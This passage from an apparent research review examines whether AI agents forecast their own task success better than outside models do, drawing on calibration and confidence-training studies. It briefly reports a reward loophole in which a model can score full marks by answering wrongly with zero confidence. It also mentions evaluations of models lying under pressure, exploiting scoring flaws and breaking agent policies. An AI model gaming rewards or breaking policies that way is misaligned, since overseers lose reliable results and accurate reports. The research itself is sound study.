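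| Qwen3-32B | Itself, untrained | 87.0% | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B trained on its record | 87.3% | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | General forecaster | 87.1% | 0.029 | 0.877 |

The gap between 0.584 and 0.849 for Llama3-70B compares an untrained forecaster with a trained one. When Llama is trained on its own record, the general forecaster's lead shrinks to 0.061, and the general forecaster was trained on eight models' records while Llama was trained on one. Even so, the general forecaster outperformed Llama with about a ninth of its parameters. The Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B results are better evidence for the view, because the general forecaster wasn't trained on either model's record. It still forecast both at least as well as a version of Qwen3-8B trained specifically on each of them. Qwen3-32B's own untrained forecasts were nearly as good at ranking, so a strong model's self-forecast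 isn't necessarily poor.

Xiao and colleagues trained versions of the forecaster with less information to find out what it relied on. For Llama3.1-8B's results, the AUROC was 0.781 from the question alone, 0.852 with the chosen option added, and 0.890 with the full response. The last increase suggests that the wording of a response helps predict whether it is right, and an outside evaluator can read the wording as well as the model that wrote it. Removing the target model's name from the version given only the question and the chosen option lowered its AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, so knowing which model had answered helped very little.

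The forecaster did need some data from the same kind of question to be well calibrated. When Xiao and colleagues tested the exam-trained forecaster on trivia questions, its AUROC of 0.896 matched that of a forecaster trained on trivia, but its calibration error (ECE) was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

### One scale of difficulty, many thresholds

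Most users ask a model in words whether it can do something, rather than consulting a fine-tuned forecaster. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) studied how models answer that question. It gave 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 421 and 1,000 items from each of six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, academic subjects, contract law, two levels of competition mathematics, and scientific programming. Before attempting each item, the model read it and answered yes or no to whether it could get it right without further help.

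Suppose two models rank ten questions in the same order of difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest three and the other answers yes to the easiest eight. They disagree on five questions, so an ordinary correlation between their answers would be low, even though their rankings are identical. They differ only in their thresholds, the points in the ranking where their answers change from yes to no. The sign of a threshold difference is that the same model answers yes in every disagreement.

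Moran and Whiting used a statistic designed for this situation, the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each yes or no comes from a hidden continuous signal with a bell-shaped distribution:

model *i* says yes when *Z*ᵢ > *t*ᵢ

Here *Z*ᵢ is model *i*'s signal for an item and *t*ᵢ is its threshold, which the researchers set from how often the model says yes. The tetrachoric correlation between two models is the correlation between their signals that would produce the observed number of items where both say yes. The researchers can then use factor analysis on the correlations for every pair of models to calculate how much of the variation a single shared scale accounts for.

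One scale accounted for 55% of the variation in the signals on the general-knowledge questions, 48% on the academic questions and 36% on contract law. A second scale accounted for a further 31% in contract law, so the claim of a single difficulty scale is much weaker there. Moran and Whiting argue that models that answer yes to nearly everything, or to almost nothing, make the number of scales look larger than it is. The statistical assumptions did not hold for mathematics and programming, and they treat those results as exploratory.

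Models can agree on which questions are hard and still be wrong. Their results on the general-knowledge questions also followed a single scale, which accounted for about 68% of the variation. An item's position on the confidence scale correlated with its position on the performance scale at 0.59. But on items where the models were split in both confidence and results, the correlation fell to 0.23, and on the harder mathematics set it fell from 0.43 to 0.08. The models could tell trivial questions from impossible ones but were poor at judging those in between, so an outsider could match a model's forecasts on those questions and still not forecast very well.

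### When one model is surer than another

To look for self-knowledge beyond the shared scale, Moran and Whiting compared the models two at a time. They tested whether model A does better than model B on questions that A says it can answer and B says it can't, which they call pairwise calibration. For each question, they subtracted B's confidence from A's, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and did the same with the models' results. They then compared the two lists of differences using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

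Ordinary covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, shows why this is a test of self-knowledge. Write *c* for a model's confidence and *s* for its result. Then

cov(*s*_A − *s*_B, *c*_A − *c*_B) = [cov(*s*_A, *c*_A) + cov(*s*_B, *c*_B)] − [cov(*s*_A, *c*_B) + cov(*s*_B, *c*_A)]

The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence tracks its own results, and the second measures how well it tracks the other model's results. If both models simply recognize hard questions, the brackets are about equal and the difference is near zero. The difference is clearly positive only if the models' confidence fits their own results better than each other's.

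The average τ was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on the harder mathematics set, both slightly above chance. Moran and Whiting also calculated what τ would be if the second bracket were zero, by shuffling the questions separately for each model while keeping its confidence paired with its results. On general knowledge, this τ was much higher than the real one. The models' confidence tracked their own results to some extent, but it tracked other models' results almost equally well.

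Even the small remaining effect seems to come from differences in overall ability. For example, if B gets every question wrong and always says it can't answer, the differences between A and B are just A's confidence and results. Any general sense A has of which questions are hard then shows up as pairwise calibration. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on all but one benchmark.

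They also compared one model's self-forecast with a poll. For each benchmark they took a model of about average accuracy and confidence (two models for general knowledge), asked it the confidence question 20 times with random variation, and used its share of yes answers as the forecast. The poll was the average of all the models' single answers about themselves. The poll had the higher AUROC in six of the seven cases, by 0.020 to 0.128, and nearly tied in the seventh, with 0.630 against the single model's 0.632. This means that a user with access to several models could get a better forecast by asking all of them whether they could do the task than by repeatedly asking the one that will do it. It doesn't mean that any single outside model would have done better, because averaging cancels out individual errors.

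### The exception in mathematics

Pairwise calibration held up on only one benchmark, the easier of the two mathematics sets. The average τ there was 0.072, several pairs of models exceeded 0.3, and the effect persisted between models of equal accuracy. At first sight, this seems to suggest that the models could predict which problems suited them.

Moran and Whiting then separated reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in writing, from the rest. The effect came from pairs with one model of each kind, which had a median τ of 0.129. Pairs of the same kind showed no significant effect. The prompt had asked for a brief explanation before the yes or no, and many reasoning models solved the problem in that explanation, then answered yes because they had found an answer. The researchers counted an explanation as solving the problem if it had at least three of five signs,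 such as numbered steps, algebraic notation and phrases like "which gives".

Moran and Whiting don't count a forecast based on a trial attempt as self-knowledge, because they define self-knowledge as judging one's abilities without using them. The distinction matters less to a user, since such a forecast can still be good. But trial attempts don't give the agent an advantage over an outside model, which can also attempt the problem or read the agent's attempt. The method is also hard to apply to long tasks, because an agent can solve a short competition problem while answering a question about it but can't complete a day's programming that way.

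The account also leaves a puzzle. If attempting a problem gives a model information about its own chances, two reasoning models that both attempt it should sometimes get different information, and the difference in their confidence should then be informative. Perhaps models usually rate their failed attempts as successful, so both predict success.

### Predicting behavior instead of success

Self-forecasts also had no advantage when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits. In one of the cases they collected, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the inputs were renamed a and b, it made the error in 1 of 30. The forecaster saw the original exchange and the proposed edit, and had to predict whether the behavior would change. The researchers determined the answer by running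 the edited prompt repeatedly. They counted an edit as effective if it shifted the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it shifted it by 15 points or less.

Even after training on thousands of facts about themselves, Qwen and Llama only approached or matched the performance of Claude Opus 4.8. Opus is a much stronger model, but it had no training on either model's record and only read the exchange.

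A possible objection is that fine-tuning changes a model, so it ends up forecasting its former behavior. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training another copy of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for departing from its original behavior on ordinary prompts. The copy's behavior stayed almost unchanged, but its forecasts got no better.

Newer and larger models do not clearly predict their own behavior better than outside models do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations of behavior such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. The models predicted how often they would show a behavior in each of several conditions, and the researchers correlated these predictions with measured rates. When the models saw the exact test items, the correlation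 was 0.24. When they were asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", it was 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.35, though averaging improves predictions here, as it did in Moran and Whiting's poll. A comparison without averaging also showed little advantage for self-prediction, as a model's predictions correlated with its own behavior at 0.27 and with other models' behavior at 0.25.

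One of the nine evaluations concerned success itself, with models predicting their scores in different exam subjects. Their self-forecasts correlated with their scores at 0.43, and the averaged self-forecasts of other models at 0.62. The measured scores of other models did best, at 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behavior is its own with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

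where *r* is the correlation between the model's results and the average of other models' results, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For exam subjects, the share was about 4%. That is direct support for the claim that models find the same things hard. It also makes this evaluation a poor place to look for self-knowledge, since there was almost nothing specific to each model for it to know.

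Naming the model in the question mainly biased its forecasts in its own favor. Models predicted higher exam scores and lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general.

### Replies to the view

Ashuach and colleagues object that models so often get the same questions right that an average over all questions can hide private knowledge. This objection applies to Xiao and colleagues' exam results, which could have missed a small advantage. It is weaker against pairwise calibration, which specifically measures differences between models. Ashuach and colleagues' findings are compatible with Moran and Whiting's, because the former found a faint signal in hidden states, while the latter studied models' outputs. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' explanations of their own decisions, which suggests that a little private information can reach a model's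 output when it writes at length.

Yes-or-no confidence is also a coarse measure. If A's confidence is 95% and B's is 55%, both answer yes, and pairwise calibration treats them the same. Moran and Whiting chose the format because models from different companies use percentage scales differently, but they acknowledge that a single answer with no random variation can hide a slight preference. They did not repeat the pairwise test with finer forecasts. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because Xiao and colleagues used graded probabilities and also found no clear advantage for self-forecasts.

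The most serious reply is that agent tasks differ from exam questions. An exam question takes one response, and its difficulty can mostly be judged from its text. An agent repairing the login service makes dozens of choices, each depending on what the tools return. Two agents of equal ability may fail on different repairs because one tends to edit files before reading them and the other to stop before running the tests. If such habits decide the outcome, a task's general difficulty will predict success less well, and there will be more that an agent could usefully know about itself.

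Blandfort and Pawar's results support the first part of this reply. On two evaluations of whether tool-using agents break the policies they work under, the model-specific share was about 97%, compared with 4% for exam subjects. Other models' average behavior was no use for predicting a given model's behavior in one evaluation (−0.09) and modestly useful in the other (0.38). But the models seemed poor at predicting their own behavior. Their self-forecasts correlated with it at only 0.11 and 0.22, while the averaged self-forecasts of other models reached 0.24 and 0.21. These evaluations measured rule-breaking, which may be less predictable than success, and the models saw only the opening situation before they forecast.

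An agent partway through a repair has read the code, watched tests fail and tried fixes, so it has much more information than it had at the start. If the view is right, an outside model that reads the same record should forecast the outcome just as well, but none of these experiments tested that prediction on long runs.

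## The view that forecasting is learned from past outcomes

The third view is that whether the forecaster is the agent or an observer matters less than whether it has made many forecasts and had them scored against results. Xiao and colleagues' exam results give some support to this view, since training Llama3-70B on its own marked record improved its forecasts more than replacing it with another trained forecaster did.

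This view also explains why agents that haven't been trained to forecast do it badly. Developers usually reward a model for correct answers or finished tasks, regardless of its confidence. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, this kind of training does not discourage confident errors. If forecasting skill comes from practice, scoring forecasts should improve them, and it should help an outside evaluator as much as the agent when both see the same information.

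### Training stated confidence on single answers

Researchers first trained models to state their confidence on questions with a single answer. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 in 2022 to state its confidence, with its measured accuracy as the target. Xu and colleagues in 2024 and Stangel and colleagues in 2025 instead used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring outputs more likely. Xu and colleagues based their reward on the Brier score.

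One such reward is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It is one minus the squared error behind the Brier score, so stating the true chance *p* earns the most on average:

average reward = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

A model with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average by saying 30% and 0.43 by saying 90%.

Used alone, this reward has a loophole. It reaches its maximum of 1 when success is certain, but also when failure is certain, so a model can collect full marks by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues closed the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer. With honest confidence, the expected total becomes *p* + 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*², which always grows with the chance of being right. (Their version omits the constant 1, which makes no difference to training.)

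One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be uncertain. On new questions of this kind, its calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a version trained on correctness alone. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%.

### Scoring an agent at every step

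In October 2026 Hathidara applied the same reward to agents. At each step the agent chooses an action and then gives its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole run will succeed. When the run ends, each of these forecasts is scored against the run's outcome. If the run fails, a forecast of 20% at the third step earns a reward of 0.96, and a forecast of 80% earns 0.36.

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, working in three text-based environments: household chores (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and simulated online shopping (WebShop). In the first experiments, Hathidara trained it offline on recorded runs of the untrained model. The table gives AUROCs over all steps. Its last column shows how well the trained forecasts did after a statistical adjustment for step number and output length.

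| Environment | Forecasts before training | Forecasts after training | Step number and output length alone | Trained forecasts after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training clearly helped, but the raw gains exaggerate how much the agent learned about its chances of success. The untrained agent often left out its confidence, and Hathidara counted each omission as 50%. On the steps where it gave a number, its AUROC was already 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. The WebShop figures rest on only about 20 successful steps. In two of the three environments, a formula using only the step number and output length outperformed the trained agent. The step number helps predict failure because failed runs tend to last longer, so a late step is more likely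 to come from a failed run.

The adjusted figures are better evidence of learning. After the same adjustment, the untrained forecasts scored between 0.479 and 0.534, close to guessing, so training added something that position and length don't explain. But before any training, the uncertainty in the agent's word choices predicted success with AUROCs of 0.741, 0.667 and 0.806. An observer with access to the word probabilities could therefore have beaten the trained agent in ALFWorld and come fairly close in the other two environments.

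The form of the reward made little difference to ranking. In WebShop, six rewards gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping uncertainty, while training on the task alone gave 0.559. One of the six was 1 − |*c* − *Y*|, which a forecaster maximizes by forecasting 0% or 100% instead of its true probability. Training on outcomes seems to have mattered more than the choice of formula, at least for telling successes from failures.

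Strictly speaking, these offline results are observer forecasts, because the trained model read the start of a run by its untrained version and predicted how that run had ended. This fits the third view well, since the model learned the skill from outcomes and wasn't forecasting its own work. But the results provide little evidence about whether an agent can learn to forecast its own runs.

### Knowing the task and knowing the attempt

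Hathidara trained the agent online, while it acted in ALFWorld. The agent attempted each training task six times, and the reward depended on both the task's outcome and the accuracy of the forecasts. Four variants of the calibration reward reduced expected calibration error on 128 new tasks from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. With a control that rewarded only the correct format, the error was 0.43. The agent completed about 20% of tasks both before and after training.

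Most of the improvement in ECE came from the agent learning to expect failure. Only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs, since failed runs took more steps, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. A forecaster that always stated the share of successful steps, *q*, would have scored *q*(1 − *q*), which is in the same range. Over the first three steps, the trained agent scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the roughly 0.15 to 0.16 such a forecaster would have scored.

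Ranking has to be judged separately, and the result depends on which forecasts one compares. Suppose an agent tries to fix a typo ten times and succeeds nine times, then tries the login repair ten times and succeeds once. A forecaster that gives every typo attempt a 90% chance of success and every login attempt a 10% chance has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. This score comes entirely from distinguishing the two tasks. Because the forecaster gives the same forecast to every attempt at a task, its within-task AUROC, which compares only attempts at the same task, is 0.5.

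The ALFWorld agent's improvement was mostly of this kind:

| AUROC comparison | Untrained | Trained, four variants |
|---|---|---|
| First three steps, all runs together | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| First three steps, between tasks | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| First three steps, within a task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| First step, all runs together | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| First step, within a task | 0.529 | 0.450–0.602 |

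The clearest gain was at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback on an action. When made to give its single most likely response, the untrained agent forecast a 50% chance of success on every task at that point. It could rank tasks only after seeing what its first actions did, and training let it do this earlier. The reward makes this easy to learn because, when all six attempts at a task fail, lower forecasts receive a higher reward at every step. Training therefore lowers the agent's confidence on that task from the start.

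There was no detectable gain in telling successful attempts at a task from failed attempts at the same task. Only 15 to 20 of the test tasks had both, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. Such a gain would matter in practice, because between-task skill helps a user choose which tasks to assign, but recognizing that a particular attempt at a feasible repair has gone wrong requires within-task skill.

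In TextWorld, Hathidara measured a within-task gain of 0.070 over the first three steps, but no gain over the whole run. This is weak evidence of foresight because the trained agent's within-task AUROC in those steps was only 0.506, while the format-only control reached 0.517. A larger 14B model improved from 0.697 to 0.729 in ALFWorld when all runs were compared together, but the uncertainty range included no change. Live training in WebShop was inconclusive because the agent almost never succeeded. Each 7B agent in ALFWorld came from a single training run, so chance could explain some differences between the variants.

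### Using wrong forecasts to guide training

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, also compare forecasts with outcomes, but they don't reward the forecast. After the model answers and before it gets feedback, a second prompt asks it whether the answer will be judged a success. Its prediction and the result place each attempt in one of four cells:

| | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
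|---|---|---|
| Model predicts success | Confident success | Overconfident failure |
| Model predicts failure | Underconfident success | Aware failure |

The model may also say it is unsure, in which case training proceeds as usual. When prediction and result disagree, the attempt gets extra weight:

training weight = 1 + α if the prediction was wrong, and 1 otherwise

With α at 1, the model learns twice as much from an attempt whose result it failed to predict. The same network performs the task and predicts the result, so Zhang and colleagues expected that changing how it performs the task would also improve its predictions.

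The experiments used OLMo-3-7B on chemistry questions and on tasks that require choosing the right software tool. The main measure was the share of predicted successes that failed. On the chemistry questions, it ended at 34.2% with ordinary training and 20.9% with Prospective Hindsight at α = 0.5. Giving extra weight to all failures, predicted or not, lowered it to 25.0%, so most of the benefit didn't require the model's predictions. Weighting attempts at random left the rate at 33.3%, though it raised average accuracy almost as much as Prospective Hindsight did (65.4% and 65.7%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training). On the tool tasks, the rate was 33.6% with the best setting, 36.3% with random weighting and 40.7% with ordinary training.

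The failure rate among predicted successes can fall without any improvement in forecasting. With α at 0.5, the model's success rate on the chemistry training questions rose from 23% to 73%. If it had predicted success every time, this failure rate would have fallen from 77% to 27%. The actual rate fell from 77% to 21%, so most of the drop came from better answers and a smaller part from better predictions.

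The agent's errors were mostly overconfident on single-answer tasks but mostly underconfident in longer conversations, where it had to produce schoolwork or grading comments in a style that a simulated user liked. On the single-answer tasks, 34.1% of attempts were overconfident failures and 2.7% were underconfident successes. In the conversations, 4–5% were overconfident failures and between 13.8% and 34.5%, depending on the training method, were underconfident successes. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a difference between the two kinds of task. The prompts may explain some of it, because the conversation prompt included a warning that the user hates AI-style formatting and an instruction to "be strict". A copy of the same 7B model also judged success in the conversations, so a correct prediction there means agreement with that judge.

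With α set to 1, Prospective Hindsight raised prediction accuracy from 83.5% to 87.8% with one training method, from 62.8% to 81.9% with another, and from 59.9% to 64.0% with the two combined. With α set to 2, the first method had one of the lowest rates of overconfident failure, 2.5%, but only because the model had started to predict failure nearly every time.

### Outside models trained on outcomes

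Neither Hathidara nor Zhang and colleagues trained an outside model on the same outcomes. Their results show that scoring can improve an agent's forecasts, but not that the agent learns more from the scores than an observer would. A direct test would give a separate model the same partial runs and outcomes, then compare its forecasts with the agent's at each step.

Damani and colleagues ran a similar test on single answers. The self-forecasts came from a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with their combined reward. For the outside forecasts, they started from the same model and trained a separate classifier to read a question and a worked answer and predict whether the answer was right.

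| Trained on | Forecaster | AUROC, familiar questions | ECE, familiar questions | AUROC, new datasets | ECE, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-paragraph questions | The model itself | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Multi-paragraph questions | Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Mathematics | The model itself | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics | The model itself, after studying examples of uncertainty analysis | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
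| Mathematics | Separate classifier | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

On familiar questions, neither the self-forecasts nor the outside forecasts were consistently better. The self-forecasts ranked answers slightly better on the multi-paragraph questions and much worse in mathematics, until the model was given 500 examples of how to analyze its uncertainty. On new datasets, the self-forecasts were better in every comparison.

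That result favors the agent, but privileged access isn't the only possible explanation. The model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, while the classifier gave its number directly. Without the analysis, self-forecasts from the model trained on multi-paragraph questions had an ECE of 0.26 on new datasets, slightly worse than the classifier's 0.24. The two forecasters also judged different answers, since the classifier assessed a model trained only on correctness. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the written analysis, practice on a model that kept changing, and internal representations shared between answering and forecasting. Only the last would give the agent an advantage that an outsider couldn't copy.

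There is good evidence that observers of agents can learn from outcomes too. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small network on three agents' actions and the responses from customer-service, function-calling and medical environments. The network learns to represent runs so that successes at a task lie close together and away from failures. Given some labeled attempts at a new task, it averages the positions of the successes and those of the failures, then predicts whether a further attempt will succeed by which average is closer.

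With about 33 labeled attempts per task, the network separated successful from failed attempts at the same task with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.95. These within-task figures are far higher than the ALFWorld agent's, but the comparison is uneven because the network saw whole runs and many previous results for each task. The figures show that the visible record contains a good deal of information about how an attempt is going. The agents' written reasoning added no useful signal beyond their actions and the responses, which counts against the argument that an agent's reasoning gives it information an outsider can't see.

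An observer can also learn from far more runs than one agent produces. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on more than 21,000 runs by dozens of agents, testing them each time on an agent excluded from the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the classifiers made an early prediction in about 35% of runs, and 95% of those predictions were correct. Some of their inputs compared the agent's edits with the correct solution, which a user wouldn't have, although Shi and colleagues found that the predictions relied mainly on the agent's behavior. A user also wouldn't have other agents' results on the same benchmark, which could teach the classifiers which tasks are hard.

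### New tasks and changing agents

Forecasting skills learned from past outcomes do not all transfer equally well. Hathidara tested the agent on new tasks, but only in the environment where it had trained. Damani and colleagues tested on different datasets, and the best-calibrated model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21, although its AUROC hardly changed. Xiao and colleagues' general forecaster showed the same pattern when moved from exam questions to trivia. On a new dataset, a forecaster may therefore still identify which answers are more doubtful but misjudge how often answers will be correct.

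Outside predictors seem to transfer better to new agents than to new kinds of work. When Gill and colleagues trained their network on one agent and tested it on another, the average AUROC was 0.795. Training on two agents raised this to 0.835, close to its score of about 0.86 on agents it had trained on. On an unfamiliar benchmark, the trained network did no better than an untrained one, and sometimes worse. This suggests that a company's records of many coding agents' outcomes will help it forecast a new coding agent's success, but perhaps not the success of an agent that handles customer complaints.

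The agent also changes. If it completes 20% of its tasks and its forecasts average 20%, but an update then raises its success rate to 40%, the same forecasts will be 20 points too low. In practice, training on correctness alone tends to push confidence too high. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that such training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

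That model had no special training in forecasting. None of these studies retested an agent's forecasts after it had learned to forecast and then trained further on tasks alone. The ALFWorld agent's success rate stayed flat, so its forecasts never had to adjust to an improvement. In TextWorld, the success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2% while the forecasts were still being scored, and the AUROC over all steps did not clearly change (0.723 before and 0.702 after).

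The obvious remedy is to keep scoring forecasts as the agent improves, and an observer can also learn from those scores. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a companion model learns to predict whether the main model's answers are correct. It trains on the same answers and grades as the main model, in the order they were produced as that model improved. The companion takes the main model's hidden states as input, so it suits developers more than outside customers.

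Gill and colleagues tested their predictor on a customer-service agent that was changing as it trained. The predictor stopped runs whose outcome it could predict confidently, and the agent learned from the predicted outcome instead of the real one. Ordinary training raised the agent's success rate from 20.8% to 35.0%. With the most cautious settings, which compared each run with recent attempts by the same agent and let a quarter of the attempts at each task finish, training used 10% less computation and the agent reached 35.6%. With the least cautious settings, which started from another model's attempts and required less confidence before stopping a run, training used 63% less computation, but the agent reached only 28.3%.

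## Forecasts made before, during and after a task

An ideal forecaster would do better the more of the work it had seen. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed. A forecaster that knows only this gives every run a 50% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.25. If reading part of each run lets it correctly give half of them an 80% chance and the other half 20%, its expected score falls to 0.16. Its average forecast stays at 50%, because good news about some runs balances bad news about others:

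average of P(success | early information) = average of P(success | later information) = base rate

If average confidence steadily rises or falls over the same set of runs, some of the forecasts are miscalibrated, because the average can't match the share of runs that succeed at every stage. In experiments, confidence rises during some runs and falls during others, and seeing more of the work often doesn't improve the forecast.

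### Before the work starts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve a short task while forecasting it, as reasoning models did in Moran and Whiting's mathematics test. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a "very costly mistake".

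Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, so greater ability alone doesn't seem to produce better forecasts.

A second experiment tested whether failure would make the models more cautious. A model received nine offers in a row to write a Python function, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Its earlier decisions and results stayed in the conversation. The researchers ran 512 sequences, one for each possible order of two kinds of task. Across these sequences, half of the offers were tasks that every model had solved beforehand, and half were tasks that every model had failed.

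expected profit per offer = (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted) / 2

An agent that accepts every offer earns nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per offer. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut back to accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its ranking of the tasks did not improve, but it was already somewhat better than chance, so the low-rated tasks it declined were more often ones it would have failed. GPT-4.1 accepted offers about as often at the end as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model's average forecast remained above 50%, even after repeated failures.

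The models' decisions made sense given their forecasts. At any given level of earnings, a model accepted nearly all offers above some cutoff probability and declined nearly all those below it. The models also avoided risk, so a small drop in their forecasts led to a large drop in acceptances. Their poor results came from inaccurate forecasts. A model that gives itself an 80% chance of success expects to earn 60 cents from an offer, but if its true chance is 50%, it earns nothing on average. This is fairly weak evidence that the models decided rationally, though, because each model wrote its forecast and decision in the same reply and could have made the decision fit the forecast.

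The choice of tasks also limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. On each task, either all the models had succeeded or all had failed, so no model had strengths or gaps of its own to detect. An observer that was good at judging difficulty could have forecast the results just as well.

### After the work is finished

Judging whether a finished patch works should be easier than predicting success on a task before it starts. Kaddour and colleagues compared the two on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. The agents were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

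The forecaster was a separate instance of the agent's model, so the experiment can't show what an agent learns by doing the task. After the run, the forecaster read the issue and the patched code but not the run's log, and it still couldn't run tests.

| Agent and base rate | What the forecaster saw | Mean forecast | AUROC (95% interval, where reported) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
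| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Task and code | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Finished patch | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Finished patch, with bug-finding prompt | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Task and code | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Finished patch | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Finished patch, with bug-finding prompt | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.53 | 0.51 |
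| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Task and code | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Finished patch | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Finished patch, with bug-finding prompt | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The forecasts were so overconfident that always predicting the base rate would have given a better Brier score than any of them. The base-rate scores would have been 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Across all the methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed patches put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of those for successful patches put it below 30%.

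Without the bug-finding prompt, forecasters were slightly worse at ranking the tasks after seeing the patch, for all three agents. The intervals are much too wide to show that seeing the patch hurt their forecasts. But if they could usually recognize a bad patch, the AUROCs would have been well above 0.58.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the forecaster and distracts it from the difficulty of the task. In one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success before the run because the agent might not know the setting's exact name. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. Reassurance can't be the full explanation, because the average forecast rose by only three points for GPT and fell for the other two models.

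The bug-finding prompt was meant to counter this effect by having the forecaster search for flaws in the patch before giving a probability. In one case, a patch added a book identifier to a list of fields to retrieve, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that a later step would still leave the identifier out of the response and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed. The bug-finding prompt raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

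The prompt reduced overconfidence in all three models, but a model can become less overconfident just by lowering every forecast. GPT did this, lowering its forecasts by 11 points for successful patches and 12 for failed ones. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary forecasts improved its calibration far more than the prompt did. The prompt may have helped the other two models tell successful patches from failed ones. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, but chance could explain both differences.

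Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether the models were overconfident because they favored their own work. On a sample of 25 patches, both models rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. GPT was in fact the more successful agent on the full 100 tasks. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so a preference for their own work can't explain the main result.

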